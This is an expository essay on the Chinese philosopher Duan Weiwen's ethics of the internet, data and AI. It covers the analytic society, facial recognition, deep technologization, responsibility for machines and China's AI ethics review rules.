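# Duan Weiwen's Philosophy of AI Ethics

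## From internet ethics to the ethics of information civilization

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes on the ethics of the internet, big data and artificial intelligence. Duan works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing, the state research academy for philosophy and the social sciences. Duan's approach to AI ethics starts with the society in which a system runs, whereas much of the literature starts with the system and looks for faults in it, such as a biased training set or a goal that its designers never intended. Duan sees AI as part of a wider change in which digital technology reorganises social life and people's understanding of themselves, and treats AI ethics as largely a matter of governing that change.

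The subject here is what scholars of technology call a sociotechnical system, meaning technologies together with the people, institutions and rules through which they work. The philosopher Peter Hershock explained the idea with an example at a 2021 forum in Hangzhou where Duan also spoke, according to *Ethics in Digital Governance*, a summary by the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that co-hosted the event. Anyone can decline to own a gun, which is a tool, but nobody can opt out of the effects that weapons technology, a whole system of practices, has on social and political life. Duan's work starts from much the same complaint that Hershock made, that most AI ethics guidelines deal with the risks of tools, such as design accidents and misuse, and overlook the risks that come from the system.

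Duan earned a first degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. *Weiwen Duan*, the Berggruen Institute's profile from Duan's 2020–2021 fellowship there, lists two posts at CASS: head of the department of philosophy of science and technology in the Institute of Philosophy, and director of the research centre for science, technology and society. At that time Duan was also leading a research project on deep technologization, the process by which science and technology reshape human life from within. Duan was still at CASS in mid-2026, when *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), listed Duan among its advisers. The report gives Duan's affiliation but not the two posts, so they are certain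 only for 2020–2021.

Duan's books include *Truss up Time* (2001), on technology and everyday life; *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (2002); *Acceptable Science* (2014), on the foundations of contemporary science; and *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (2020).

### Knowledge and power in information space

Duan explains the theory behind the early work on the internet most clearly in *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge–Power Structure"), an essay published in 2008 in a volume on applied ethics. The notes cite a 2006 Chinese edition of Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, so Duan must have finished the text between 2006 and 2008.

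Duan first asks what kind of place the internet is. "Information space" is the essay's general term for cyberspace, mobile networks and the other space-like settings that information technology creates. In one respect, it is a container in which the world appears as information. People extract data from everything they can know, convert it into a form computers can process, and use the result to control things in real time. The idea comes from the German philosopher Heidegger, who held that modern technology presents everything, including human beings, as stock waiting for use. Even knowledge becomes detached from whoever produced it and circulates as a resource to make, trade and consume.

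People also live in information space. They look for what concerns them and put out information for others to find, so what is near or far depends on attention. They share this space, but most of them did not set its terms. Duan describes a "worldmaking power" that reshapes what people attend to and how they meet.

The pairing of knowledge with power comes from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that modern knowledge about people is also a means of disciplining them. His model was the panopticon, a prison in which inmates behave because a guard may be watching. To show how knowledge and power are linked online, Duan lists the parties who build information space: users, access and content companies, public and non-profit services, makers of hardware and software, industry regulators, government departments and states. Those with the most knowledge and power dominate the others,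 and two feedback loops maintain their dominance.

One loop is the "technology spiral", in which each advance in information technology raises demand for more of it and so strengthens its suppliers. The other, the "market spiral", is what economists call a network effect. Duan cites Metcalfe's law, under which a network's total value grows roughly as *n*², because each of its *n* users can reach *n* − 1 others. Ten times the users means about a hundred times the value, and staying outside becomes a greater disadvantage. Users create this value, but Duan argues that ordinary users seldom gain a leading position, however many there are, because the market spiral builds on the technology spiral.

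This kind of control seldom needs to forbid anything. Companies in the attention economy design their products around desire and turn the attention they collect into wealth for a few, while the people absorbed in those products stop asking whether the powers over them are legitimate or just. Duan describes the resulting harms as alienation and "falling", Heidegger's term for drifting into doing what everyone does to avoid having to choose. Users build online identities from what they imagine others see. They lose their sense of time in games designed to tempt them and steer their attention. The information-poor fall further behind. Duan also writes guardedly about "information barriers". Filtering may serve security, but it can also keep out neutral information and new ways of producing knowledge. It generally leaves corrosive entertainment alone because too many interests depend on it, and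 consumers end up bearing part of the burden.

For Duan, an ethics that could get past this structure has to begin with the right to obtain and publish information and with rights to privacy, intellectual property, security and cultural diversity. At a minimum, these are negative rights, which others must not violate. Duan argues that some of them should also become positive rights, which somebody has a duty to fulfil, because people cannot do without the artificial environment of information space and access to information has become a need of life. Duan calls this justice for information ecology, on the model of environmental justice. People are also responsible for what they do online, including its long-term effects offline.

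In Duan's view, online communities should govern themselves in a repeating cycle. Members agree on an initial consensus and a first set of rules, and when a conflict arises that the rules don't cover, they negotiate new ones. Each user also needs an ethics of the self, a practice of reflection and self-management, because each ultimately faces the screen alone. Duan sets two conditions on this practice, that one person's fulfilment must not obstruct another's and that present pleasure must not use up the capacity for later growth and happiness.

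Duan's account of the problem is stronger than his remedy, self-management. If designers use temptation to capture users' attention, and network effects make it hard to leave, then self-management leaves users to resist a more powerful party. Duan also looks for a counterweight in grassroots power, such as consumer campaigns, public comment and the disclosure of information. He takes a list of requirements for empowerment from the World Bank (access to information, participation, accountability and the capacity to organise locally), but neither these nor the grassroots measures oblige a platform to change its design.

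### Information civilization and the analytic society

The 2008 essay typically portrays users as tempted by what they see on a screen, but a decade later Duan was writing about the use of databases to measure people.

The name for the subject had meanwhile broadened to information civilization (信息文明), by which Duan means a society organised around digital information, data and algorithms. Other Chinese philosophers were already using the term when *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* came out. *基于技术哲学视野的信息文明特征* (Xiao, 2015) examines its characteristics from the standpoint of the philosophy of technology. *The meaning of Information Civilization and Its Contemporary Value* (Cheng, 2017) argues that it is something new, neither a consequence nor an extension of industrial civilization. Duan contributes to the ethical side of this discussion, where the broader term makes a difference.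 An ethics of cyberspace can treat online conduct as a special field with its own rules, as the 2008 scheme of self-governing communities still did. Once lenders, employers, hospitals and police all work from data, online conduct is no longer a separate field, and even people who never go online have records.

Duan described how such a society works in two articles, 《人工智能与解析社会的来临》 ("Artificial Intelligence and the Coming of the Analytic Society", 2019) and 《面向智能解析社会的伦理校准》 ("Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analytic Society", 2020). Wang Shijun (2024) quotes from both in the journal *智能社会研究*. Duan's argument draws on two senses of 解析, which means to analyse or parse and can also refer to the resolution of an image.

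In the passages that Wang takes from the 2019 article, Duan compares data to the lens, whose arrival he dates to the thirteenth century, because data bring people's conduct into view as a quantified record. Algorithms then find regularities in that record, and prediction depends on these regularities. Finally, the data work like a social mirror that both reveals and constructs the social reality it represents.

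That last claim is the most ambitious, and it needs a mechanism. Credit gives a simple illustration, though not one of Duan's. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose score falls below a certain line. Some of those people would have repaid a loan, but they never get the chance to show it, so their scores stay low. If landlords and other lenders use the same score, those people grow poorer and become less able to repay, as the score predicted. The score has then helped cause the condition that the bank thought it was measuring. This happens only if institutions act on the data, which is why Duan's claim is about a kind of society rather than about databases.

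Wang places these passages inside another theory, which is easily confused with Duan's. The German sociologist Christoph Kucklick calls the coming order a "granular society" (微粒社会). Kucklick argues that data are now so fine-grained that averages are no longer useful and every person stands out as a unique case at work, in elections and in matters of health. Kucklick starts from the differences between people, whereas Duan starts from the observation of conduct and how others use it.

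Kucklick also reports, in a figure Wang sets beside Duan's lens, that Facebook can tell a user's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy from public "likes" alone. A prediction can be accurate enough to make money for an advertiser and still be a poor account of any particular person. Suppose a program is right 88% of the time both about people who have some trait and about people who lack it, and that one person in twenty has the trait. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait, and the program flags 44 of them. It also flags 114 of the 950 who lack it, so it is wrong about nearly three-quarters of the people it flags.

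Duan made a related point in the Hangzhou talk. If more men than women like watching Argentine football, a data system will probably label a viewer of Argentine football as male, and will keep the label whatever the viewer's gender. According to the Berggruen Institute's summary, Duan appeals here to Hans Vaihinger, the German philosopher of the "as if", who held that people form their picture of the world to find their way around in it, not to copy it. Similarly, a platform that gauges its users' minds needs only a picture it can work with. The lens is therefore a slightly misleading comparison, since a lens that showed things wrongly would be useless, but an operator can profit from a profile that is wrong about many individuals if it is right often enough overall.

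*Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (Duan, 2022), apparently the English version of the 2020 article, proposes remedies. In the abstract, Duan calls for boundaries on the abuse of these technologies and is wary of "social computing", which calculates how people behave in order to influence their behavior. Duan argues that this aim calls the value of human conduct itself into question. Duan also wants an "ethical reflection arc" that can restrict and correct abuse. The phrase recalls the reflex arc, the nerve path that pulls a hand back from a flame, and like "calibration" it suggests correction that continues for as long as the system runs. Duan's concern in 2008 was the user alone with the screen.

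### Facial recognition

Duan planned to work on the case of facial recognition during the Berggruen fellowship. The Berggruen Institute announced that Duan would lead the drafting of a comprehensive report on what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology and from its own cultural and philosophical background. No published version of that report has surfaced. The Hangzhou talk, in which Duan led a discussion titled "People Under the Gaze of Data", is the nearest thing to it, but it deals with data surveillance in general.

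A facial recognition program converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others on file. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but identifying a passer-by means comparing their face with every face in a database, which creates more chances for error. With a false match rate of one in a million and ten million faces on file, each search returns about ten wrong candidates. People also can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

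Xing (2021), in *Facial Recognition*, reports a Chinese case that fits Duan's argument well. Some property sales offices used cameras to work out whether visitors had come independently or through an introduction, which could decide who earned a commission and what discount the buyer got. A saying spread on the Chinese internet that anyone going to look at a house had better wear a helmet. The camera records each visit, and the office classifies the visitor by matching that record against earlier ones. Because the office acts on the classification, being a "walk-in customer" becomes a fact about the buyer that affects the price.

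Xing also draws attention to the manual workers behind the high technology, who are usually invisible and often exhausted. The metaphors of lens and gaze leave out these workers, who are as much a part of the sociotechnical system as the camera is. An ethics concerned only with watchers and watched will overlook them.

*Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2019) addresses the technology more directly. It sets out the technology's two sides, summarises the risks and compares the rules in different countries. It also stresses that other kinds of biometric recognition raise very similar concerns. If this is right, a law about faces alone would leave much the same risks in place for fingerprints or voices. Duan's argument extends beyond biometrics, since the buyers would have had the same grievance if the sales office had sorted its visitors by their phone signals.

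### Whether the wrong goes beyond privacy

Duan thinks that "privacy," the word most people would use for that grievance, misses a good deal. Duan observed in Hangzhou that people worry about someone exposing their calls and chats, whereas data analysis mostly uses metadata, such as when a call took place, how long it lasted, and where the caller was. Duan was likewise less concerned about Facebook's influence on particular users than about the chance that platforms will discover how to control emotion and opinion across a whole public.

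Duan calls this style of rule "soft biopolitics", biopolitics being the management of people as living populations. The idea draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's contrast between Foucault's disciplinary society and a "society of control". A disciplinary society puts people into schools, barracks and hospitals to correct them, whereas in a society of control people move about freely while others watch, predict and steer their behaviour. Duan describes data as a new skin. Contact with places and people leaves marks on it, and an unfavourable mark that nobody can remove is a "data scar". In the extreme case, which Duan calls "possibility management", earlier data determine a person's present and future opportunities.

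We can test whether this is a separate wrong by taking privacy out of the case. Suppose the house-hunter agreed to the cameras, the company never leaked or sold an image, and no person ever looked at one. The house-hunter could still pay more because of a label they didn't know about and couldn't dispute. That is a complaint about power and fair treatment, and it would stand even if the label were correct.

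Yet past records have long affected people's chances. Universities admit by examination and banks lend on credit history, and few people think either practice wrong in itself. Examinations are tolerable because candidates know what they test, can challenge a mark and can usually sit them again. The objection to possibility management must therefore be that its criteria are secret, that its marks never fade, or that one score follows a person everywhere, rather than simply that it uses the past to allocate the future. The image of the scar captures the permanence. Duan asked the audience whether society can apply such management comprehensively, but did not say what its limits should be.

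The law already addresses part of the problem. At the same forum, the legal scholar Xu Ke reviewed how China's Personal Information Protection Law responds to automated decisions, and argued that people should have the right to know, to receive an explanation, to refuse, and to have a human being intervene. These rights would help the house-hunter, but they do much less about the steering of public opinion, where no single user has a decision to contest. Duan attributes the gap to "culture lag", the sociologist William Ogburn's term for law and ethics falling behind a fast-changing material culture. The lag may be real, but the form of the rights is also a problem here, because individuals exercise them one at a time while the steering affects a whole population.

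A defender of privacy can answer that the concept covers more than secrecy. On a broad account, privacy is control over how information about oneself spreads and what others do with it, so the sales office does violate it. This answer is a good one for the single buyer, and it makes the dispute partly about how to define privacy. It works less well for the Facebook case, because a platform could learn to influence a crowd from data that each member had willingly shared.

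The gravest Chinese case is the state's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) describes this practice and its mismatch with the language of AI ethics then emerging from public and private bodies in China. Loss of privacy is a small part of the wrong. Watching people because of their ethnicity treats membership of a people as grounds for suspicion, and more accurate cameras would make this worse.

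Duan's vocabulary of a one-way gaze and lasting marks closely describes how surveillance in Xinjiang works, but the principle that condemns it, that nobody should suffer for belonging to a people, has to come from elsewhere. In the Berggruen Institute's summary of the Hangzhou talk, Duan's examples were Google, Facebook, Tesla and a passenger who leapt from a ride-hailing vehicle, and none was a state programme. Duan does not oppose government by data, and in the talk praised the use of technology to make management and governance more efficient. But Duan also warned of "machine bureaucracies" and of the belief that technology alone can solve social problems, and called for a new social contract to balance technical progress against risk. To cover Xinjiang, that contract would have to bind the state as firmly as it binds the platforms.

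## Deep technologization and human–machine relations

A data scar limits what other people will let someone do. Duan's work on deep technologization addresses technology that goes further by changing the person who uses it.

The Chinese term, 深度科技化, combines the word for "deep" (深度), the everyday word for science and technology (科技), and a suffix similar to "-ization" (化). No formal definition in Duan's own words has been found. The best guide to its meaning is the title of a research project, 智能革命与人类深度科技化前景的哲学研究 (roughly "A Philosophical Study of the Intelligence Revolution and the Prospect of Humanity's Deep Technologization"), which Duan led as chief expert from 2017 to 2022 with funding from China's National Social Science Fund. English translations vary. The Berggruen Institute's *Is Technology a "Smart" Drug?* (2021), an account of a book event in Beijing, uses "Deepening Techno-Scientific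 Nature of Human Beings". In all versions, human beings undergo the process, and the word "prospect" in the Chinese title suggests that Duan thought it was unfinished.

Deep technologization is different from people simply using more technology. A household that buys a third television uses more technology but stays much the same. Someone who has followed a navigation app since learning to drive, however, may never have formed a mental map of the town. When the phone dies, that driver is lost in a way that an older driver is not, even if both have spent equal time with the app.

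Neither of the Berggruen Institute's descriptions of the project gives its research questions or findings. Duan's articles on the analytic society and the 2020 book on information civilization appeared during the project, so they may have come out of it, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

### The "smart drug" talk

The fullest public statement of something like deep technologization was made at the Beijing event, probably not by Duan. On 4 September 2021, Duan and Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University, presented *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* (《技术有病，我没药》), a book they wrote with Yang Qingfeng and Yan Hongxiu. About 60 people attended the talk at a bookshop, and as many as 15,000 watched online. The drug in the talk's title refers to an old question about whether technology is a poison or a remedy. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler,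 whom the book discusses, answered that it is both, using the Greek word *pharmakon*, which can mean either.

The Berggruen Institute's summary opens its main passage with "Liu Yongmou said" and names no other speaker after that. In Liu's account, science once belonged to aristocrats, and technology was seen as low cunning. The two merged in the second half of the nineteenth century, and technology's practical success then allowed it to challenge science for first place, a reversal that the summary calls the "rebellion of technology". Technology has since penetrated body and spirit and begun to influence the "physical and mental design" of humankind. Liu says that people obsessed with technology end up exhausted and passive. They can only do as Lucy did when she came down from the trees, and give up the idea of "technological supremacy", though nobody knows how to live with technology properly.

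*The Rebellion of Technology* is also the title of one of Liu's books, so Liu is the most likely source of the whole passage, including the image of Lucy, though the institute's writer may have added that. The phrases "era of deep tech" and "new world", the latter referring to technology, come from the organiser's introduction. Duan shares responsibility for the book, but the summary attributes no remarks to him.

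Lucy is a better symbol of slow, partial change than of a clean break. She belonged to an earlier species, *Australopithecus afarensis*, and lived in Ethiopia about 3.2 million years ago. Others had walked upright before her, and she probably still climbed, so she was not the first human to descend from the trees, as the summary calls her. Her example better fits a change in which people pick up new habits long before they lose the old ones. In Liu's account, people keep the technology but have to give up a belief about its rank.

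### A judge who changes

Without Liu's words, Duan's own position has to come from the project's title and from Duan's writing of the same period. Together they support an argument in three steps, although the arrangement is a reconstruction:

1. Technology enters people's bodies, their minds and the institutions they live under.
2. The human being who was supposed to judge and control technology changes as a result.
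3. Ethics therefore cannot assume a fixed human user who stands outside the technology.

Duan's evidence for the opening step is strongest on institutions, where it comes from the work on the analytic society. In the article on ethical calibration, Duan adds that nobody has yet properly examined the values behind "dataism", the outlook that favours turning the world into data. The evidence on minds comes from remarks in the 2008 essay on attention and online identity. Duan says much less about bodies, beyond the metaphor of data as a skin.

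The idea of a fixed user is still common in China, including in official writing. Yang Jianlei, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article from a journal of the Communist Party's Qiushi publishing house, describes AI as a new instrument of production with no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. In this account, humans remain the subject, and AI frees them from dull and dangerous work. Yet Yang also writes that machines have developed from passive tools into active collaborators, and that workers are evolving into "super-individuals" who oversee complex decisions. This partly departs from the idea of a fixed user, because the workers change along with their equipment.

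Other philosophers dispute that people have changed much. In *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*, Wei Meng and Ma Delin trace three stages in the merging of people with devices: internet platforms introduced a cyborg way of knowing, mobile phones made it ordinary, and a more symmetrical partnership between human and machine is now taking shape. They deny that any of this has altered the basic form of everyday life, and conclude that the "posthuman" era has not arrived. But they also warn that living with these devices makes experience shallower and people more alike, and recommend slowing down. These warnings only make sense if technology already changes people to some degree, so they disagree with Duan's second step about how far the change has gone.

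In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa argues that AI and gene editing are altering human nature, and he accepts this change and is hopeful about it. He argues that people raise their own intellectual powers as they invent and improve such technologies, and that from now on they will have to take a conscious part in their own evolution. He finds popular opinion incoherent because it denies that human beings must change yet despairs of what AI will do to them.

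The validity of the last step depends on how strongly one reads it. A writer might be deciding whether to rely on an AI assistant that saves time the writer values at 4 but erodes a skill the writer values at 6. Relying on it would be a net loss of 2. If after a year the writer values the skill at only 1, the same choice looks like a gain of 3. Anyone who surveys established users will therefore find them content, whether or not they have lost something that mattered. An ethics based on users' satisfaction assumes what it needs to prove, and to this extent Duan's conclusion holds.

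Judgement is still possible, because the writer's earlier opinion counts as evidence, as do the opinions of people who never adopted the assistant. Change can also improve judgement. Plato criticized writing in written dialogues, and his long training in letters made him a better critic of it. If technology spoiled the judgement of everyone it touched, the theory of deep technologization would itself be suspect, since its proponents use computers too. The defensible conclusion is that ethics needs more than one perspective, including those of people the technology has changed less.

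### Plasticity and the relational self

Duan's own response is to ask how people might change for the better. In the abstract of *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (2024), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the plasticity of human intelligence, Duan judges that large language models have produced machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence. AGI, meaning a machine with the general range of human intelligence, has therefore become a goal that engineers can keep approaching. Duan describes such AI as both a mirror of human intelligence and a "synthetic intelligence" based on human data. Duan thinks humanistic thinkers should spend less time dreading that AI will harm people or imprison human nature, and more time making human intelligence more plastic.

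Of the two descriptions of AI, "synthetic" better captures how people and models influence each other. A mirror shows whoever stands in front of it. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text by many people, so it can produce a sentence that none of them wrote. A student who adopts that sentence may mistake an idea drawn from many people's writing for their own. Some of what the student then publishes will end up in the training data of later models. This mutual influence explains why Duan expects human intelligence to change through contact with AI.

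Duan's proposal asks for plasticity, but a mind that adapts easily to new tools may also adapt easily to whatever a platform's designers want from it. The users in Duan's 2008 essay were, if anything, too easy to shape. The proposal therefore needs a condition about who does the shaping. The essay's "ethics of the self" could supply that condition, but only for users strong enough to resist the designers.

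Cheng Sumei, a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, describes the effects on the person in more detail. In *A Deep Inquest into Human Nature Resulting from the Artificial Intelligent Revolution*, Cheng (2024) distinguishes the technologization of the body, through gene editing and brain–computer interfaces, from that of the spirit, through the internet, big data, the metaverse and wearable devices. Sun Zhouxing had already written of a double technologization of body and spirit in *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* (2019), and expected it to bring about a new form of humanity close to the future society that Marx imagined. Cheng's conclusion, which is less tied to one political future, is that the change reopens questions about where the body ends and what gives life dignity and meaning, and begins a second process of "human beings becoming human beings".

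The distinction between body and spirit is hard to maintain. Cheng classes wearables under the spirit, but a glucose monitor's alarm changes what its wearer eats, and therefore the body. Still, the distinction is useful because it includes genetic and neural technology, which Duan tends to leave out by emphasizing data.

Cheng and Duan both think that technology is altering the human being whom ethics took for granted, and both worry about algorithms that quietly steer people. In *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution* (2024), Cheng argues that such persuasion makes it hard to apply principles like autonomy and voluntariness. In the articles on the analytic society, Duan looks for limits on those who analyse conduct. Cheng, more radically, wants a new ethical framework built on a "relational self", a person made up of ties to others and to technology. The framework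 would also include new accounts of ownership, now that people share so much, and of labour, now that machines do more of it. Cheng (2025) extends the argument to philosophy, saying that technology is eroding its traditional foundations and calling on philosophers to rebuild their discipline together with science and technology.

To illustrate the difference in emphasis, suppose a sleep tracker reports a bad night to someone who woke up feeling fine, and that person then feels tired all day. Cheng's questions are about the person's relation to their own body. Duan's work suggests asking who else receives the score, such as an insurer, and what they do with it. The idea of a relational self suits Cheng's questions well but complicates Duan's. If the wearer's tie to the tracker is part of who they are, it is harder to separate their choices from the manufacturer's, which a complaint of manipulation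 requires.

### Who answers for machines

The same boundary matters when a machine does harm. Duan was writing on approaches to robot ethics by 2015, and in 2021 he published an article whose title describes a path from robot ethics to "moral machines". Robot ethics usually concerns the people who design and use robots, whereas a moral machine would apply ethical rules itself. The title also includes the phrase 人机伴生, "humans and machines growing together". Chinese geologists use 伴生 for minerals found in the same ore. The phrase implies a closer bond than that between a worker and a tool, but leaves open whether the machine has moral standing.

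The American philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of ethical agency in machines. Machines at the lowest level merely have ethical effects. Those at the second have safety built into their design, as an autopilot does. Those at the third reason explicitly about right and wrong, but it could still make no sense to blame them. Those at the highest level are full ethical agents, with consciousness and free will like those of adult humans.

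Chinese writers hold positions along much of this scale. Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, see AI moving from instrument to collaborator to "quasi-subject", because it increasingly shapes how people perceive situations and act in them. They want an ethics of responsibility that is no longer centred on humans alone, and would put it into practice through value-sensitive design and shared governance. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* (2026), a Marxist analysis, rejects any such change in AI's status. It argues that moral subjects form through practical activity in society, whereas AI is a product of that activity and has no purposes of its own. Treating AI as a moral subject would, in its view, weaken people's judgement and hide the people who hold power behind it.

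Duan's 2024 paper does not fit fully into either camp. An intelligence comparable to human intelligence is more than an ordinary tool, but one made from human data still depends on people, and Duan does not claim in the paper's abstract that it can bear responsibility. Duan's 2008 essay gives a firmer clue, because its list of the parties who build information space includes no machines. If Duan still holds to that list, responsibility must lie with some combination of people and organisations, however lifelike the machine. This is an inference from Duan's social theory, though, and Duan may have qualified it in the articles on robots.

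Care robots show how much such an answer leaves unresolved. The Berggruen Institute's *COVID-19 and Care Robots* reports that, at a seminar Duan hosted, Wu Tianyue of Peking University examined them as physical bodies, social resources, carriers of data and artificial agents. Wu's categories help to divide up responsibility. If a robot drops a patient because a joint fails, the manufacturer is most obviously responsible. If there are too few robots, the hospital or health service must justify who goes without. If recordings leak, whoever stores them is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot chooses a bad way to lift a particular patient, but no part has failed and nobody gave a wrong instruction.

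A hospital could deal with that case by making a nurse responsible for every lift, but deep technologization weakens this solution. A nurse who has not lifted anyone by hand for years may no longer notice when the robot is about to do it badly, and would then be blamed for an accident they lacked the skill to prevent. A hospital that wants nurses to answer for the robot therefore also has to keep them in practice at lifting patients by hand.

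## Responsible innovation and the governance of AI

Duan uses the term "deep-seated ethical risk" for dangers that come from a change in the sociotechnical system, not from a single fault or misuse. For example, a nurse who works with a care robot may lose the skill of lifting patients, which no inspection of the robot would reveal. In *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, Duan (2025) applies the term to AI and the life sciences. In the abstract, Duan explains how such risks arise and how people come to see them, then proposes five strategies for reducing them.

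### Risk without a fault

Duan argues that the ethical risks of a new technology are structural, so understanding them requires looking at how the technology transforms the system around it. Bank lending, which is not Duan's example, can illustrate this. Suppose a town has five banks, and each wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would have repaid. If the banks make their mistakes independently, a good borrower's chance of being turned down by all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five then buy the same AI model, which is as accurate as their loan officers were, they will all refuse the same people, and one good borrower in ten won't be able to get a loan from any of them. The real change would be smaller, because loan officers' mistakes are never fully independent, but an audit of any one bank would still find it as accurate as before.

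*Ethical risks of frontier science and technology* (Lu Xiao, Liu Huihui and colleagues, 2024) also lists the restructuring of society as a feature of frontier risks. It sorts the risks under seven headings, including safety, privacy and the environment. A reviewer could check one bank's project against all seven and still miss the loan problem, because that problem depends on what the other banks have bought.

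Duan next claims that risk perceptions and ethical norms are forms of collective cognition, which the groups concerned hold as working assumptions and keep updating. The Chinese face-swapping app ZAO is a good example. Almost as soon as it came out in August 2019, users complained about privacy and copyright. Regulators told its parent company to correct the problems, and the messaging platform WeChat restricted access to it. New rules, apparently prompted by the affair, then required online services to label audiovisual content made with deep learning. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), the German think tank MERICS treats the case as evidence that public pressure can change Chinese regulation, within limits set by the political system.

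Finally, Duan holds that perceptions of risk can be changed, and that they shape and expand the room for innovation. This is the most hopeful part of the argument and the easiest to abuse. A regulator worried about a lending model might allow a small trial, learn where the model fails, and then have good reason to permit wider use. But a lender could also use advertising to make borrowers worry less about the same faults. Both would reduce perceived risk and give innovators more room, but only the trial would justify the change. The abstract doesn't distinguish between the two, although Duan's warnings about platforms that steer public opinion suggest that the difference matters.

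### What Duan takes from responsible innovation

Updating norms while a technology is still taking shape is also central to responsible innovation, which means steering research and development by anticipating effects, involving those affected and changing course in response. It addresses the Collingridge dilemma, which Guo Li and Shang Bowen (2023), in *应对“科林格里奇困境”*, find in financial technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Responsible innovation tries to make small corrections in between.

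Wang Shuo (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, traces responsible innovation to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme and lists six dimensions: public engagement, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. Duan's 2025 abstract doesn't use the phrase, so the debt to this approach is an inference from Duan's idea that the groups concerned revise norms together and preference for acting before harm occurs. Duan came closer to the phrase in China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022), hoping that science and technology would become a "responsible, trustworthy and passionate force for good".

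Duan's structural view also exposes a weakness in responsible innovation as companies usually practise it, one project at a time. Each of the five banks could consult borrowers, test the model and correct its errors, yet all five could still turn away the same people. Somebody has to examine the projects' combined effects, but no single innovator has much reason to do so.

### The five strategies and the Chinese rules

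China was already building a system of ethical governance when Duan wrote, and he offers the strategies as a way to advance it. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology on 20 March 2022, according to an editor's note to Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu's *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* (2022). Ten ministries and agencies followed with general review measures in September 2023. *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review* (Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, 2024) lists promoting responsible innovation among the measures' aims. Ten departments adopted trial measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*.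 In November 2026 China founded a national science and technology ethics society, which the 2022 opinions had called for, as Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports.

There is no evidence that Duan influenced any of these documents, and the 2025 paper appeared too late to have influenced the first two. MERICS names Duan among the particularly influential scholars in ethics research, but leaves open how far scholars can influence policy directly.

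Duan's abstract names the five strategies without defining them, so this section relies on their usual meanings. An ethical boundary for scientific inquiry puts some research off limits whatever its likely benefits. The obvious case is that of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist whose gene-edited babies caused a scandal in 2018. The idea was not new in China, since Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu had already listed research no-go zones among existing proposals. For AI, the closest equivalent is a limit on design. The science ministry's guidelines of 30 November 2026, described in Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), bar robots from hiding that they are machines or imitating human identity in ways that could mislead people. They also require developers of robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities to prevent over-reliance.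 This requirement is close to Duan's worry about deep technologization, although the nurse belongs to none of these groups.

The 2026 measures set an ethical or legal threshold, the point at which work needs closer scrutiny, by listing three kinds of AI system that outside experts must also check. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) summarises these as human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can shape public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. An explainer in the trade newspaper CENA sets out the procedure. The developer's own ethics committee, or a service centre that it hires, reviews the project first. An expert group under a local authority or ministry then has 30 days to judge whether that review was sound. The committee makes the final decision and generally reviews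 the project again at least every six months. If the risks change greatly, the whole process starts over. This is fairly close to Duan's continual updating, but the committee updates its judgement of a project rather than the norm it applies.

Legal thresholds also raise the question of when ethics should become law. Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen (2022), in *The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization*, want the law to organise ethical deliberation and then give its results some binding force. Without something like this, a company could treat each of Duan's provisional norms as just another opinion.

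Open and comprehensive governance presumably involves more people than the developer and the regulator. MERICS reports that Duan advocates public participation and oversight. The Chinese system, by contrast, makes institutions primarily responsible for reviewing themselves, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains.

MERICS's main finding counts most heavily against self-review. MERICS found a wide gap between China's AI principles and its practice, and attributed much of it to conflicting incentives. The party-state puts political security above individual rights, and it is also a major customer of the companies that pledge to behave ethically. One of these, the facial recognition company Megvii, set up an ethics committee, but an outsider it listed as a member said he had never joined. The finding is not known to be aimed at Duan, and MERICS credits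 him with preferring work on the risks of particular applications to abstract prescriptions.

The rules have improved since 2021, when MERICS complained that technology firms making medical AI fell outside the existing review committees. The new rules require companies that create AI models to set up a committee or use an outside one. The science ministry has also issued guidelines for medical imaging, which cover both the development of algorithms and their use in clinics, according to *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).

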